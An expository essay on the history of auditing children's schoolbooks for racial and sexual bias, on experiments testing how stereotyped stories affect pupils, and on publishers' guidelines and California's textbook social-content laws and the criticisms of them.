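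Asian Americans appeared chiefly as laborers and servants. One of nine histories that Marjori Lee examined in Oregon mentioned Chinese Americans only as railroad builders. Albert Yee looked at 300 social studies textbooks and described the usual coverage as a photograph or a line or two, such as a recommendation to visit San Francisco's Chinatown.

Auditors also began to count older characters, and their work shows that it can be hard to separate a stereotype from a fact. Phyllis Barnum objected in 1977 that older characters in 100 children's books were less healthy than younger adults, but this is also true of real older people. Her finding that they made up only 3.3% of the characters is stronger evidence of bias. Edward Ansello, who studied 656 books, thought the typical portrait was boring rather than hostile. Three words, "old," "little" and "elder," made up 83% of the physical descriptions.

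### The Council on Interracial Books for Children

Several of these studies came from the Council on Interracial Books for Children, a nonprofit that had campaigned since 1965 for storybooks and teaching materials without racial or sexual bias. The council reviewed books and commissioned audits. In 1974 it published "10 Quick Ways to Analyze Books for Racism and Sexism," a checklist that parents and teachers could use themselves.

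Five of the ten steps are for storybooks. Readers look for stereotyped and token figures in the illustrations, and ask whether the white characters hold the power, whether a black child has to excel at sport or get top grades to win acceptance, and whether the plot would still work with the sexes reversed. The other five are for school textbooks and include checks on the author's perspective, loaded words and the choice of heroes. One step is to look at the copyright date, because few children's books before the late 1960s reflected a multiracial society.

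The checklist helps someone judge a single book, but it has no rule for adding up the answers, so it can't show whether one publisher's books are better than another's or whether books are improving. Librarians still draw on it. Breslin, Dahlen and colleagues (2021), in *Rubric to Evaluate Asian American and Pacific Islander American Youth Literature*, name it as an inspiration but call their own rubric a guide, not a checklist.

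*Asian Americans in Children's Books* (1976) was the Council on Interracial Books for Children's most ambitious audit of the period. Eleven Asian American reviewers spent a year finding and reading every children's book about Asian Americans that was in print or in use in schools and libraries. They found 66, published between 1945 and 1975, including 30 about Chinese Americans and 27 about Japanese Americans. They concluded that all but one or two were racist, sexist and elitist. In their view, the books usually presented Asian Americans as foreigners who all look alike and choose to live in quaint communities.

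The reviewers objected just as strongly to books that flattered Asian Americans as a "model minority," successful through hard work and good manners. They argued that this portrayal hid the racism Asian Americans had faced and implied that other minorities had only themselves to blame. This was the same bootstrap pattern that the Wisconsin group found in a different set of books.

They stated their politics openly in a preface, writing that the American system maintains racism and sexism for economic advantage and that a book on these subjects should encourage children to struggle against oppression. By this standard, a story in which decency and fair play overcome bigotry is a bad book, and they considered nothing more damaging to children than such a story. A reader who rejects the premise would pass books that they failed. But they printed their criteria and a review of each of the 66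 books, so readers could separate the political complaints from the factual ones, such as the complaint that an illustrator had drawn Chinese Americans in clothes they did not wear.

### How reliable the audits were

The auditors seldom chose their books at random. Women on Words and Images took popular readers, Turetsky took readers from one city, and Kepner and Koehn took series that publishers were advertising. Popular books are sensible for learning what most pupils read. The Wisconsin and Asian American reviewers examined only books about the group in question, so they could describe how authors portrayed it but not how often authors left it out. Luff avoided some of these difficulties in her 1989 thesis, *Gender Stereotypes in Elementary Reading Textbooks*, by drawing her stories at random.

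A more serious weakness is that *Dick and Jane as Victims* does not report how often its coders agreed. Specialists in content analysis had known since the 1930s and 1940s that coders find it hard to agree on anything they must interpret, and most of the study's themes required interpretation. The coders also knew each character's sex when judging whether the character was brave or dependent, so they may have read the same behavior differently in a boy and a girl. They could have guarded against this by having someone hide the names and pronouns first.

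How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. Steele counted 85 boys and 9 girls in strenuous activities. If the true numbers were equal, she would have had to misjudge what at least 76 children were doing, always in the direction that widened the gap, which is hard to believe. In the imaginary set of 700 stories, the gap in dependency would also remain after many coding errors, but moving 20 of the 200 girls' stories into the mastery category would remove the gap in mastery.

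Many of the auditors were campaigners and had reason to find bias. But auditors who belonged to the group portrayed could also notice false details that an outsider might miss. Mary Gloyne Byler, a Cherokee editor at the Association on American Indian Affairs, relied on such readers systematically. To compile a list of recommended books, the association asked Indian adults and teenagers to read from a pool of well over 600 and to report, among other things, which ones made them "feel good" about being Indian. Byler said that the well-intentioned books were, if anything, worse than the rest. Her readers' reactions are evidence about offense that counting faults could not provide, but they do not show how often a fault occurs.

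Other people's counts suggest that the campaigners did not exaggerate the numbers. The Princeton group's 29% is close to the figure that three researchers had published before the women's movement of the 1960s began, and its 147 male occupations are close to Weitzman and Rizzo's total of more than 150. Much later, a team led by the sociologist Janice McCabe counted characters in nearly 6,000 children's books from across the twentieth century. Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011) reports that males dominated most heavily between 1930 and 1969. The books McCabe's team studied were not schoolbooks, so the support is indirect, and it covers only how many males and females appeared. The 1970s evidence about characters' courage or dependency still rests largely on the auditors' own judgment.

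## Experiments on whether stereotyped materials affect pupils

Audits can show that a reading book stereotypes girls or leaves out black families, but not how the book affects the children who use it. In their 1980 review for the US Commission on Civil Rights, Wirtenberg and colleagues concluded that research had shown that stereotypes and omissions in textbooks damage children's understanding of themselves and the world. They also reported effects on self-esteem, schoolwork and careers.

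Some of the studies they cited could not support such a conclusion. The Harvard psychiatrist Alvin Poussaint, for example, drew on interviews with minority students. One Mexican American student remembered a history book's statement that the Mexican general Santa Anna knew he was facing "a superior class of men," and asked whether this meant that he himself was inferior. His account is good evidence that a passage can hurt a pupil and stay with him. It does not show how many pupils react this way, or that the hurt leads to truancy and poor marks, as Poussaint believed it often did.

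Surveys have a different problem, because children who read different books usually differ in other ways too. *Children's Books Solidify Gender Stereotypes in Young Minds* (Heuring, 2021) reports that girls are more likely than boys to have books about girls read to them. If girls who own many such books hold particular views, those views may have come from the parents who chose the books.

An experiment avoids this problem if it assigns books to children at random. The two groups will then have similar parents, teachers and television habits on average, so a large difference between them afterward probably comes from the books. However, most of the experiments in the 1980 review compared improved books with ordinary ones. If children who read the improved books became more tolerant, that shows books can do good, but not that the ordinary books were doing harm, since the children who used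 them may have stayed as they were.

### Attitudes toward other people

The review gave the most detail on a 1969 experiment by John Litcher and David Johnson, educational psychologists at the University of Minnesota. In a midwestern city, they compared 34 white second-graders who used a multiethnic reader for four months with 34 who used an all-white one. The children took four tests before and after:

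- choosing a playmate from two dolls that differed only in skin color
- picking out the "intelligent" or "poor" children in a set of portraits
- saying who did not belong in a picture of a mixed group, such as three white boys, a white girl and a black boy
- deciding whether words like "honest" and "lazy" best described black people, white people, both or neither

On all four tests, the children who had used the multiethnic reader responded significantly more favorably to black people. This is an impressive result, but the tests are not four independent confirmations, because the same 68 children took them all. The experiment was also small. With 34 children in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread). That is a large effect for a change of schoolbook. An experiment of this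 size will usually miss smaller true effects and will overestimate those it does detect.

Even so, the 1969 result complicates the case against "color me brown" books. The multiethnic reader showed black characters with middle-class traits in integrated settings, much like the books that Joan Baronberg and James Banks criticized. If the result is sound, such books can make white children friendlier toward black people, even if the books teach nothing about racism.

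Other early researchers also found that attitudes followed the reading, as these examples from the review show:

| Study | Pupils | What they read | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, 1944 | White junior high school students in Atlanta | Favorable portrayals of black people | More favorable than in a matched group |
| Fisher, 1965 | Fifth-graders | Six stories about American Indians | More favorable, especially when pupils also discussed the stories |
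| Tauran, 1967 | Eight third-grade classes | Favorable or unfavorable stories about Eskimos | In the direction of the stories |
| Roth, 1969 | Black fifth-graders | Black studies materials for three months | More favorable toward both black and white people |

Tauran's experiment is the most relevant to the claim of harm, because some of his pupils read unfavorable stories and came to think worse of the people in them. A study by Susan Jenkins, a graduate student at Arizona State University, also suggests harm. She examined a reading program in which the consonants were boys and the vowels were sickly girls. When the first vowel arrived, some of the consonants shouted, "A girl's no good for work or play." The longer children had used the program, the more stereotyped their views of the sexes were. But the classes that used it for two years may have differed in other ways from those that used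 it occasionally or never.

A larger and better documented experiment, reported in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), tested both stereotyped and counter-stereotyped stories. The researchers recruited children aged 6 to 11 at a science center and included 336 of them in the study. A researcher read each child two short stories. In the stereotyped version, a boy loved math and grew up to be, for example, a math professor, while a girl loved reading and became a writer. The counter-stereotyped version swapped the sexes. A third group heard about swimming and tennis.

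The team timed the children at a sorting task, because asking them directly whether girls can do math would have made the purpose obvious. In one round, a child pressed one button for boys and math words and another for girls and reading words. Another round paired boys with reading and girls with math. A child who sorts faster when boys and math share a button probably associates math with boys. The task makes it harder for children to give the answer they think the researcher wants, but a child can make this association without believing that girls can't do math.

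Children who had heard the stereotyped stories associated math with boys more strongly than those who had heard stories reversing the stereotype, by 0.49 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child in the first group had a stronger association than about 69% of children in the second. The children were randomly assigned to the two groups, so this is good evidence that stories can shift an association for at least a few minutes.

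It is less clear which stories caused the shift. Compared with the sports stories, the stereotyped stories significantly strengthened the association, by 0.30 standard deviations. The counter-stereotyped stories weakened it by 0.21, which was not significant. These figures suggest that removing stereotypes matters at least as much as adding exceptions to them. However, the team tested the sports group a few months after the others, so assignment to that group was not random.

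Two short stories at a science center are also very different from a year of lessons. In *The impact of gender-fair versus gender-stereotyped basal readers* (2009), Karniol and Gal-Disegni compared first-graders whose schoolbooks for the year portrayed the sexes fairly with others whose books were stereotyped. Abad and Pruden's review, *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (2013), reports that children with the fairer readers thought more activities, such as baking a cake or playing in mud, were suitable for both sexes. This was a natural experiment, meaning that the researchers did not decide which children used which books. That makes it realistic, but other differences between the classes may explain part of the result.

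In Bangladesh, children who received stories written to promote equality were more likely to agree that boys and girls alike should do chores and play football. The audit *Sexist textbooks* (2024) cites this as an exception to the "limited" evidence on how biased textbooks affect children. The children may have learned which answer the adults wanted rather than changed their minds, which is a risk whenever the questions closely resemble the lesson.

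Abad and Pruden describe an experiment in which first- and fourth-graders listened to two picture books and retold the stories. Some children changed details to fit gender stereotypes and kept doing so after the researcher corrected them. In another study, 32 preschoolers preferred stereotyped stories but remembered unusual ones better. Auditors who count characters that defy stereotypes cannot assume that every pupil will remember those characters accurately.

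There is fairly strong evidence that reading can change attitudes in the short term. Researchers have found such changes in several countries, toward different groups and with different kinds of test. The evidence that the changes last is much weaker. Most experimenters tested children immediately, and one team that retested its preschoolers after a week found that the initial drop in stereotyped thinking had disappeared. Home life can erase a difference between the groups in a randomized experiment, although it is unlikely to create one because the groups go home to similar families. A child who hears about a girl mathematician on Monday may hear the opposite message from relatives and television for the rest of the week.

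### Interest in occupations

Block and colleagues' stories changed children's views of other people more than their views of themselves. A girl may, for example, come to believe that women can be engineers without wanting to be one. The study found no significant effect on how strongly children associated themselves with math, how much they said they liked it or how good they thought they were at it.

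Barbara Sandberg and Mary Alice White of Columbia University's Teachers College gave 75 fifth- and sixth-graders pictures and descriptions of various jobs, changing only the sex of the person doing each one. Both boys and girls were more interested in a job when someone of their own sex was doing it. Wirtenberg and colleagues cite the study, a 1978 conference paper, as evidence that books full of men narrow girls' ambitions. By the same reasoning, a book that replaced every male engineer with a woman would make engineering less attractive to boys, so a publisher would do better to show engineers of both sexes.

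Stories about women in unusual roles have more consistently changed children's ideas of what women can do. Kathryn Scott and Shirley Feldman-Summers reported in 1979 that third- and fourth-graders who read stories with heroines such as an explorer became more likely to say that girls could do the things in the stories. Abad and Pruden caution that the effect may not extend to activities the stories leave out. *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls’ and Women’s Gender Stereotypes* (2018), a review that covers commercials and visits as well as books, reaches a generally positive conclusion about girls' beliefs but notes exceptions.

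In Zimbabwe, girls in grades 4 to 7 spent a year reading short biographies of women in traditionally male careers. Afterward, more than 73% of them had switched from a traditional career goal to a non-traditional one, according to Abad and Pruden, and significantly fewer girls in the comparison group had changed their goals. Yet many of the readers still thought that some household tasks were only for women or only for men, and that a married woman should not take a job that kept her from her duties at home. A girl who said she wanted to be a pilot might therefore still give up that goal when she married.

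After a year of such biographies, these girls almost certainly understood their purpose, so some may have named the careers they thought the researchers wanted to hear. However, their other beliefs persisted, which suggests that they were not simply giving approved answers to everything. The evidence that materials can change the jobs children say they want is therefore moderate. It is good for jobs that a story shows, but poor on how long the interest lasts and whether it spreads to other jobs.

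### Reading and learning

Better portrayals might also help children learn, perhaps because children pay more attention to characters like themselves. In Detroit in 1963, Gertrude Whipple, a language education official in the school system, compared a multiethnic reader with an all-white one. She tested first-graders in 12 inner-city classes, of which four were all black, four all white and four mixed. Each class used one reader for 30 days, took tests and then switched to the other. This design compares each class with itself, so differences in ability or teaching between classes don't favor either book. It works only if half the classes start with each reader, because otherwise the book used second benefits from an extra month of practice.

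Children recognized words and read aloud better with the multiethnic reader, and 76% preferred it. Whipple thought they read better because they were more interested, since a child who enjoys a story guesses ahead and uses the context to work out unfamiliar words. That is plausible, but the interest need not have come from seeing characters of one's own race. More than 80% of the boys in the all-white classes also chose the multiethnic series, although the other reader had plenty of white characters. Whipple compared two whole books that differed in more than the race of the characters, so the multiethnic one may have had better stories or more familiar city scenes.

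In 1973, Albert Yee and Marvin Fruth published a bigger study of 50 mostly black elementary school classes. Pupils whose social studies lessons included black history scored significantly higher than those who had the usual lessons, and the boys did unusually well. But teachers, administrators and historians had prepared both the new curriculum and the tests. If the tests included material that only the new lessons covered, pupils who had taken those lessons would score higher.

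To isolate the effect of a portrayal, researchers have to keep everything else on the page the same. In 2010, Jessica Good, Julie Woodzicka and Laura Wingfield used the same chemistry text with photographs of only male scientists, only female scientists or an even mixture, according to the Geena Davis Institute's 2015 summary, *The Effects of Gender Stereotypic and Counter-Stereotypic Textbook Images on Science Performance*. Girls understood the lesson better with pictures of women than with pictures of men, and boys did better with pictures of men. Big Think asked whether schools can raise girls' scores this way only by lowering boys'.

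The design is excellent, but the sample is tiny. SheHeroes' *Women in Science* reports 81 ninth- and tenth-graders, which makes an average of 13 or 14 pupils in each group when they are divided by sex and by three sets of pictures. With groups this small, a difference between two of them must be about 1.1 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than twice the difference that Block and colleagues found on a measure much closer to the content of their stories. The result therefore justifies running a larger experiment, but not redesigning a textbook. *Stereotype threat* (2010), a blog post about the study, quotes the researchers' view that fixing textbooks would most likely not end the gender gap in science.

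Larger studies of related questions have produced mixed results. *On the origins of gender gaps in education* (Huang, Yi and Rozelle, 2025) reports a trial with 5,224 Chinese fifth-graders. A printed line saying that girls read better than boys lowered boys' reading scores, but its effect on the gap between the sexes was not significant. The line stated the stereotype explicitly just before a test, whereas a photograph in a chemistry book only implies one.

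The biggest experiment on portrayals in teaching materials involved undergraduates. In *More than a token photo*, Costello, Driessen and colleagues (2025) prepared biology assignments about the work of 12 scientists from groups underrepresented in the field. Of the three versions, the first gave the scientist's name and pronouns, the second added a photograph, and the third added several photographs and an interview about the scientist's life, including obstacles such as learning English or facing discrimination. More than 3,700 students at 36 American institutions took part, and instructors used the versions in random order in successive terms.

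The interviews made students feel more connected to the scientists, and these students also reported more engagement with the assignment. The effect was strongest among students who shared an underrepresented identity with the scientist. Photographs alone were not enough, as Schultheis, Bellard and colleagues (2026) stress in their advice to teachers in *DataVersify*. This is the best evidence so far for the old complaint about tokenism, and it suggests publishers gain little by adding diverse portraits to an unchanged text.

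But the researchers did not include assignments about white men, because they wanted to feature scientists from excluded groups. An interview with a white man about his hobbies and failures might also have made the work more engaging. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that biography matters than that the scientist's identity does. It also measured students' self-reported interest and effort, not how much biology they learned.

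The evidence that fairer portrayals improve comprehension is weak. There is better evidence that they can make the material more interesting, which may help pupils learn, but the large experiment did not test whether greater interest led to more learning.

### Choices made years later

Reformers hope that a girl who reads about women scientists at seven will be more willing to study physics at eighteen. Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had checked whether the effects of storybooks on children's beliefs or behavior lasted. We have to look at experiences other than reading to judge whether effects on later choices are plausible.

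Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?*, found that brief classroom visits by women who worked in science affected what French high school students chose to study at university. In early results, 14.5% of final-year girls whose classes had a visit entered selective, male-dominated science programs, compared with 11% of those whose classes did not. The researchers observed what students did, which is much better evidence than a stated ambition. However, unlike a child looking at a picture in a second-grade reader, these girls met a real person, could ask her questions, and soon had to choose what to study.

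Japan used to teach boys industrial arts and girls home economics, but later put them in the same classes. Hara and Rodríguez-Planas (2021), in *Long-Term Consequences of Teaching Gender Roles*, traced the effects of this reform into adulthood and linked it to women's stronger attachment to paid work. They found "suggestive evidence" that a change in beliefs about the roles of men and women was responsible. Schooling can apparently have lasting effects on such choices, but this reform changed what pupils learned to do, not just how their books portrayed people.

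Teachers may matter more than books. Alan, Ertac and Mumcu, in *Gender Stereotypes in the Classroom and Effects on Achievement*, studied children whose teachers were assigned largely by chance. Girls taught for more than a year by a teacher with traditional views of gender did worse on math and verbal tests, and the effect grew with longer exposure. Boys were unaffected. A teacher can also undermine a good textbook by skipping or mocking its new passages. The attitudes of Fisher's fifth-graders changed most when they discussed the stories as well as reading them, an early sign that good teaching can strengthen a book's effect.

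A direct test of textbooks would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 390 pupils in each group if they randomly assign pupils individually. Schools normally give the whole class the same book, and classmates share a teacher, so a realistic trial would need several times as many pupils. Researchers would then have to follow the pupils for a decade, during which the pupils would read many other books. A school district that was replacing its readers gradually could make the trial much cheaper by drawing lots to decide which schools got the new edition first.

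## Publishers' guidelines, state laws and the dispute over them

Publishers and legislators acted without waiting for a trial of this kind. Within a few years of the first feminist audits, the biggest American schoolbook publishers had written fairness rules for their editors, and California had passed a law against sex bias in teaching materials. The rules covered much the same things auditors had been counting. Critics of the rules soon complained that publishers were now leaving out other groups, or anything that might offend someone.

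### What publishers told editors to change

In 1972 Scott, Foresman, which published the Dick and Jane readers, issued a leaflet called *Guidelines for Improving the Image of Women in Textbooks*. In one example, printed in Time, the leaflet advised historians to write that women in ancient Egypt "had" considerable control over property, rather than that the Egyptians "allowed women considerable control over property." Both versions report the same facts, but the second treats "the Egyptians" as men and women's control over property as a favor from them. The textbook statement that women were "given" the vote has the same fault.

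The leaflet also covered what characters do and feel. Kathryn Scott (1980), in *Message to Publishers*, quotes its advice to show both men and women cooking, washing the car and taking care of children, and its reminder that males can be "fearful, weak, mechanically inept, and illogical."

McGraw-Hill followed in 1974 with guidelines that went further into grammar and vocabulary. Joan Beck, in *Nonsexist Language That Makes Sense*, a Chicago Tribune column from that October, listed many of the changes, including these:

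| Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|
| man's achievements | human achievements |
| the best man for the job | the best person for the job |
| manpower | workforce |
| congressman | member of Congress |
| housewife | homemaker |
| The average American drinks his coffee black. | The average American drinks black coffee. |

English has no single pronoun for "he or she," so the editors reworded sentences to avoid needing one where they could, as in the coffee sentence. Beck thought this much more sensible than inventing the pronoun "ne," as a teachers' magazine had proposed. The editors also ruled out phrases like "buxom blonde" unless writers described men in the same way. They wanted McGraw-Hill books to give women an equal chance to be bold and solve problems, and to show some men as gentle or immature.

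By the end of 1975 Ginn, Holt, Houghton Mifflin and Macmillan had also issued guidelines, some of which covered race as well as sex. As late as 2001, *Equal Treatment of the Sexes*, a style guide from the Christian publisher InterVarsity Press, took most of its advice from McGraw-Hill's guidelines. One of the style guide's examples replaces "Pioneers moved west, taking their wives and children with them" with "Pioneer families moved west." The old wording is inaccurate as well as impolite, since the wives were pioneers too.

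An editor can check for a word like "congressman" page by page, but has to read a whole series and keep count to find out whether boys are ever shown as fearful or whether girls solve their share of the problems.

### Whether the books changed

Gwyneth Britton and Margaret Lumpkin, professors of education at Oregon State University, reviewed hundreds of new editions to check whether publishers had followed their own guidelines. In their 1977 report, quoted by Wirtenberg and colleagues, they found "no substantive change" in the revised and new series. Publishers told critics that immediate changes would cost too much. Britton and Lumpkin thought the guidelines had helped to protect the old books, because parents and campaigners assumed that better ones were on the way. Joan Baronberg had made a similar point about the recolored readers of the 1960s.

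Their verdict of "no substantive change" came early. Most of the guidelines dated from 1974 or 1975, and a reading series takes years to write, illustrate and print, so publishers had probably started many of these editions before the guidelines existed. The verdict is also too strong for mathematics books. In two of the three series from 1975 to 1977 that Henry Kepner and Lilane Koehn examined, the word problems included more females than males.

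Three years later, Kathryn Scott found progress in two new reading series, but it was uneven. Many of the main characters were girls, and many of these girls were active, competent and assertive. The boys were still strong and silent, and busy with sports and adventure. Scott called this a new double standard, in which girls could do anything but boys had to stay in charge. Two series cannot represent a whole industry, but the result makes sense, because most of the criticism in the best-known audits concerned the portrayal of girls. A publisher could respond to it by adding heroines without making any of the boys gentler.

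In *Some Practical Ideas for Confronting Curricular Bias*, David Sadker credits the guidelines with making textbooks "much improved" but still "far from bias-free." Textbooks may have improved, but publishers also faced new state laws, organized buyers and a changing society, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the guidelines caused.

### Why the states decide

Campaigners first hoped for help from the federal government. Title IX, passed in 1972, forbids sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money, and federal money helped pay for schoolbooks. In May 1973 the committee that had audited the school readers in Kalamazoo, Michigan, filed a complaint with the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. According to Time, the department hoped to settle the matter by voluntary agreement. Meanwhile the school system produced a 154-page handbook for correcting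 the readers line by line. Teachers were to reread one story, for example, with "Nan" in place of "Dan" and ask whether it was just as much fun.

In 1975 the department left textbooks out of the rules that put Title IX into effect. It recognized that stereotyped textbooks were a problem but feared that regulating them would violate freedom of speech. *Textbooks and curricular material* (2004), the exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides that nothing in the regulation requires, prohibits or limits the use of particular textbooks. Parents therefore cannot use the regulation to make a school drop a textbook, whether it is sexist or feminist.

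That left the buyers, meaning the roughly 20 states that approve textbooks centrally and the school districts that choose their own elsewhere. A state can keep a biased book off its approved list, though it cannot stop a publisher from printing it. Britton and Lumpkin complained that states with fairness laws did not enforce them. California made a more serious attempt, and in 1973 local groups from the National Organization for Women were already serving on a task force that reviewed books under the state's new law. California is also the largest state market, so publishers had good reason to write their national editions with its rules in mind.

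Other states leave more to local judgment. Guidance from Washington State's education office (OSPI, 2026) requires reviews of materials to include a check for bias, but lets districts adapt the state's model form to the subject and to their own policies.

### California's standards

The fullest explanation of California's rules is the 1982 edition, which a law journal reprinted in *California's "Social Content" Guidelines for Textbooks* (1985). Several of its rules set targets for things that auditors had measured.

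| What auditors had reported | California's rule |
|---|---|
| Stories about boys outnumbered stories about girls by five to two | Both sexes appear about evenly, in number and in importance |
| Males had 147 occupations and females 26 | Men and women appear in an equally wide variety of jobs |
| Boys did the experiments while girls watched | The sexes have about equal shares of active and problem-solving roles, and of success and failure in them |
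| Black characters were mostly servants, and later often athletes or entertainers | Ethnic groups appear in each kind of work in "fair proportion" |
| Asian Americans appeared as foreigners | Books show ethnic groups in the mainstream of American life and identify them as Americans |

A book had to have roughly equal numbers of each sex, and it could not demean, stereotype or patronize anyone because of sex or race. Other rules, including those on jobs and activities, applied only "to a reasonable degree." The instructions recommended that reviewers count but not rely on counts alone. For example, a reviewer could give one picture of a woman in a highly unusual job as much weight as a short story about two men.

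The standards use equal shares as the baseline for the sexes, even in jobs that few women hold. For ethnic groups, the 1982 edition defines "fair proportion" as a range of percentages based on the current population.

Publishers can't reliably meet the population standard just by choosing characters without prejudice. If a group makes up 5% of the population and authors draw 20 characters at random from the population for each reading textbook, the group will be missing from about 36% of the books. The 1982 edition also told reviewers to judge each volume of a basic series separately, so a publisher could not make up for a shortage in one book with a surplus in the next. To be sure of meeting the standard, an editor had to plan how many characters in each volume would come from each group.

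The state allowed exceptions for accuracy and for books with a narrow subject. A story about women in sports did not have to mention men, and a book about Scandinavian immigrants could have a mostly Scandinavian cast. The 1982 edition acknowledged that pupils might laugh at a coal mine with equal numbers of men and women, and recommended including a few women so that girls could still imagine doing the job. Classic literature could keep its old attitudes if the pupils' edition discussed them. A note in the teacher's edition did not excuse a bad passage, so Kalamazoo's handbook would not have counted in California.

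The current rules date from 2013. The California Department of Education's *Social Content Sheet*, which summarizes them, keeps the requirement of approximately equal numbers and "fair proportion," and adds sections on sexual orientation and gender identity. It warns publishers not to omit or gloss over historical cruelty such as slavery and the Holocaust.

California justified its rules by their expected effect on children. The 1982 edition argued that teaching materials would "very likely" contribute to the good or bad effect of school on pupils, and the state still hopes to "influence students' school experiences constructively," according to the California Department of Education's *Social Content Review*. Experiments support part of this, since they show that stories can shift children's attitudes for a short time. But they do not show that equal numbers of girls and boys have more effect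 than, say, a 40% share of girls, so the case for exactly equal numbers rests on fairness.

### The law and the review

Two sections of the state's education law give these standards their force. Section 51501 of the California Education Code has three parts:

- The state board and local school boards may not adopt materials containing anything "reflecting adversely upon persons" because of race or ethnicity, gender, religion, disability, nationality, sexual orientation or another characteristic that state law protects.
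- Materials must be factually accurate, follow the adopted curriculum and meet accepted professional standards, "rather than advocacy, personal opinion, bias, or partisanship."
- A local board may not ban properly adopted materials because they contain "inclusive and diverse perspectives."

Section 60040 of the California Education Code tells boards what to include. They may choose only materials that, in their judgment, "accurately portray the cultural and racial diversity of our society." Such materials must cover:

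- what people of every gender have contributed, in every kind of work from the trades to the professions and management
- the part that different groups have played in developing California and the country, naming Native, African, Latino, Asian and European Americans, Pacific Islanders, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities, and adding other ethnic, cultural, religious and socioeconomic groups
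- the role and contributions of entrepreneurs and of labor

In 1982 the same section referred to "men and women," "American Negroes" and "Mexican Americans," and did not mention religion, disability or sexual orientation. Its present wording comes from Assembly Bill 1078, which took effect on September 25, 2023. The latest changes to section 51501 come from Assembly Bill 715, which became law on October 7, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB715* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026.

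Reviewers check a book in one of two ways. If a publisher wants the state board to adopt a program for kindergarten through eighth grade, a panel made up mostly of teachers reviews its educational and social content together. Reviewers cite each violation by a code, such as A-1 for demeaning someone because of sex. For the latest mathematics adoption, the California Department of Education's *Invitation to Submit Instructional Materials for California's 2025 Mathematics Instructional Materials Adoption* sets a fee of $8,000 per grade level. Publishers have 60 days after adoption to supply corrected pages.

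Publishers may make "edits" at this stage but not "rewrites," such as revising a whole page or adding new content. Changing "Tom" to "Ann" in a word problem would be an edit. Giving girls better roles throughout a reader would be a rewrite, so a book that needs this change should fail. A publisher who has left fairness until the end can therefore correct the number of female characters much more easily than their roles.

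Publishers can also have a book checked for social content alone. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Social Content Review*, the state education department or its agents review the book for 75 cents a printed page. A publisher whose book fails has 30 days to propose a correction, or may appeal. A book that passes goes on a public list for six years, but its publisher cannot advertise it as state-adopted.

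The state's control is limited because districts do not have to buy adopted books and may run their own reviews. The approval system is also designed for books that stay the same after approval. The California Department of Education's *2021 World Languages Adoption FAQs* requires publishers to keep approved content "static," which leaves open how the state could approve an AI system that writes new lessons for each pupil.

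### History by pressure group

The journalist Frances FitzGerald read American history textbooks from several generations for *America Revised* (1979). She objected to how publishers had replaced the old books, though she did not want those back, with their story of a country that seemed to consist of white men. What a textbook said about the past depended on what would sell, and teams of editors had added one group after another in response to complaints, without working out how the whole story had to change. The new books therefore included more kinds of people but gave no clear account of why those people had been in conflict.

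California's standards partly support her argument. The 1982 edition required books to portray diversity "as an enriching and positive element of our society." A historian may well reach that conclusion, but a state should not dictate it in advance, especially for a chapter on race riots or the exclusion of Chinese immigrants.

Defenders can reply that pressure groups had always shaped these books. Publishers had long deferred to white officials in the South, and in Detroit pressure from black parents made a history book more accurate. This rebuts the charge that reformers corrupted a neutral process, but it doesn't address FitzGerald's complaint, which some reformers shared, that the books were incoherent.

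### Ice cream, peanuts and a blind climber

In 1984 a publisher chose Pat Zettner's story "A Perfect Day for Ice Cream" for an eighth-grade reader and then asked for changes. According to the law professors who reprinted California's standards, the publisher removed a reference to the feminist Gloria Steinem and would not let one child call another a "pest." It also cut the trip to the ice cream parlor, because ice cream was junk food, and shortened the title to "A Perfect Day." The publisher explained that California had banned one of its earlier readers, mainly over a birthday party with ice cream.

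The written rule was milder than that. It asked books to emphasize nutritious food, including dairy products, and expressly did not forbid other foods. But a publisher loses almost nothing by cutting an ice cream parlor, and could lose the sale of a whole series if California rejects it, so a sensible editor will remove more than the rules require. The professors did not object to the idea that schoolbooks should not present one race or sex as superior, but thought such detailed regulations made common sense "silly (and faintly Orwellian)."

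Diane Ravitch, a historian of education and former federal education official, made this case in *The Language Police* (2003). She collected guidelines from publishers, testing companies and states, and listed more than 500 words and topics that they discouraged. Some of her best-known examples come from a proposed national reading test. Reviewers rejected a passage about a blind man who climbed a mountain, partly because it suggested that blindness had made the climb harder. They also objected to a passage on peanuts because some children are allergic to them.

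Ravitch blamed both the left, which concentrated on language and stereotypes, and the religious right, which objected to topics such as evolution and witchcraft. Her strongest point is that parents can see and dispute a school board's ban on a book, but nobody outside the publishing company knows when an editor drops a story before publication. She wanted publishers and states to make their rules public, and states to stop adopting textbooks centrally.

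Supporters of the guidelines reply that these are misuses of reasonable rules. Much of McGraw-Hill's advice was good editing, and changing "congressman" to "member of Congress" did not remove any stories. California has also corrected some of the excesses, and its current summary has no section on food. This defense is sound for the rules as written, but Ravitch was describing how frightened editors apply them.

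Her evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from the earliest campaigns against racist schoolbooks. She collected striking passages and decisions, which prove that such things happened, but she did not sample books to measure how much ordinary content they had lost. That would require comparing a random sample of stories in school readers with the originals.

### Religion and the family

Paul Vitz, a psychologist at New York University, used the auditors' own method to criticize the new books. With federal funding, he examined 90 widely used textbooks and published the results in *Censorship: Evidence of Bias in Our Children's Textbooks* (1986). He found that the text of 40 social studies books for grades 1 to 4 never mentioned an ordinary religious activity, such as praying or going to church, in mainstream American life of the time. In the reading textbooks, he found hardly any stories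 that treated marriage or motherhood as important and good for a woman. One of these textbooks changed a boy's words in a story by Isaac Bashevis Singer from "Thank God" to "Thank goodness."

The finding on religion is the stronger of the two. It depends mostly on manifest content, such as whether a church or a prayer appears on a page, which anyone can check. It also holds under any reasonable baseline, because roughly four in ten Americans at the time told pollsters they had attended a service in the past week. People For the American Way, a liberal group that often opposed religious conservatives, reviewed American history textbooks in 1986 and agreed that the books neglected religion.

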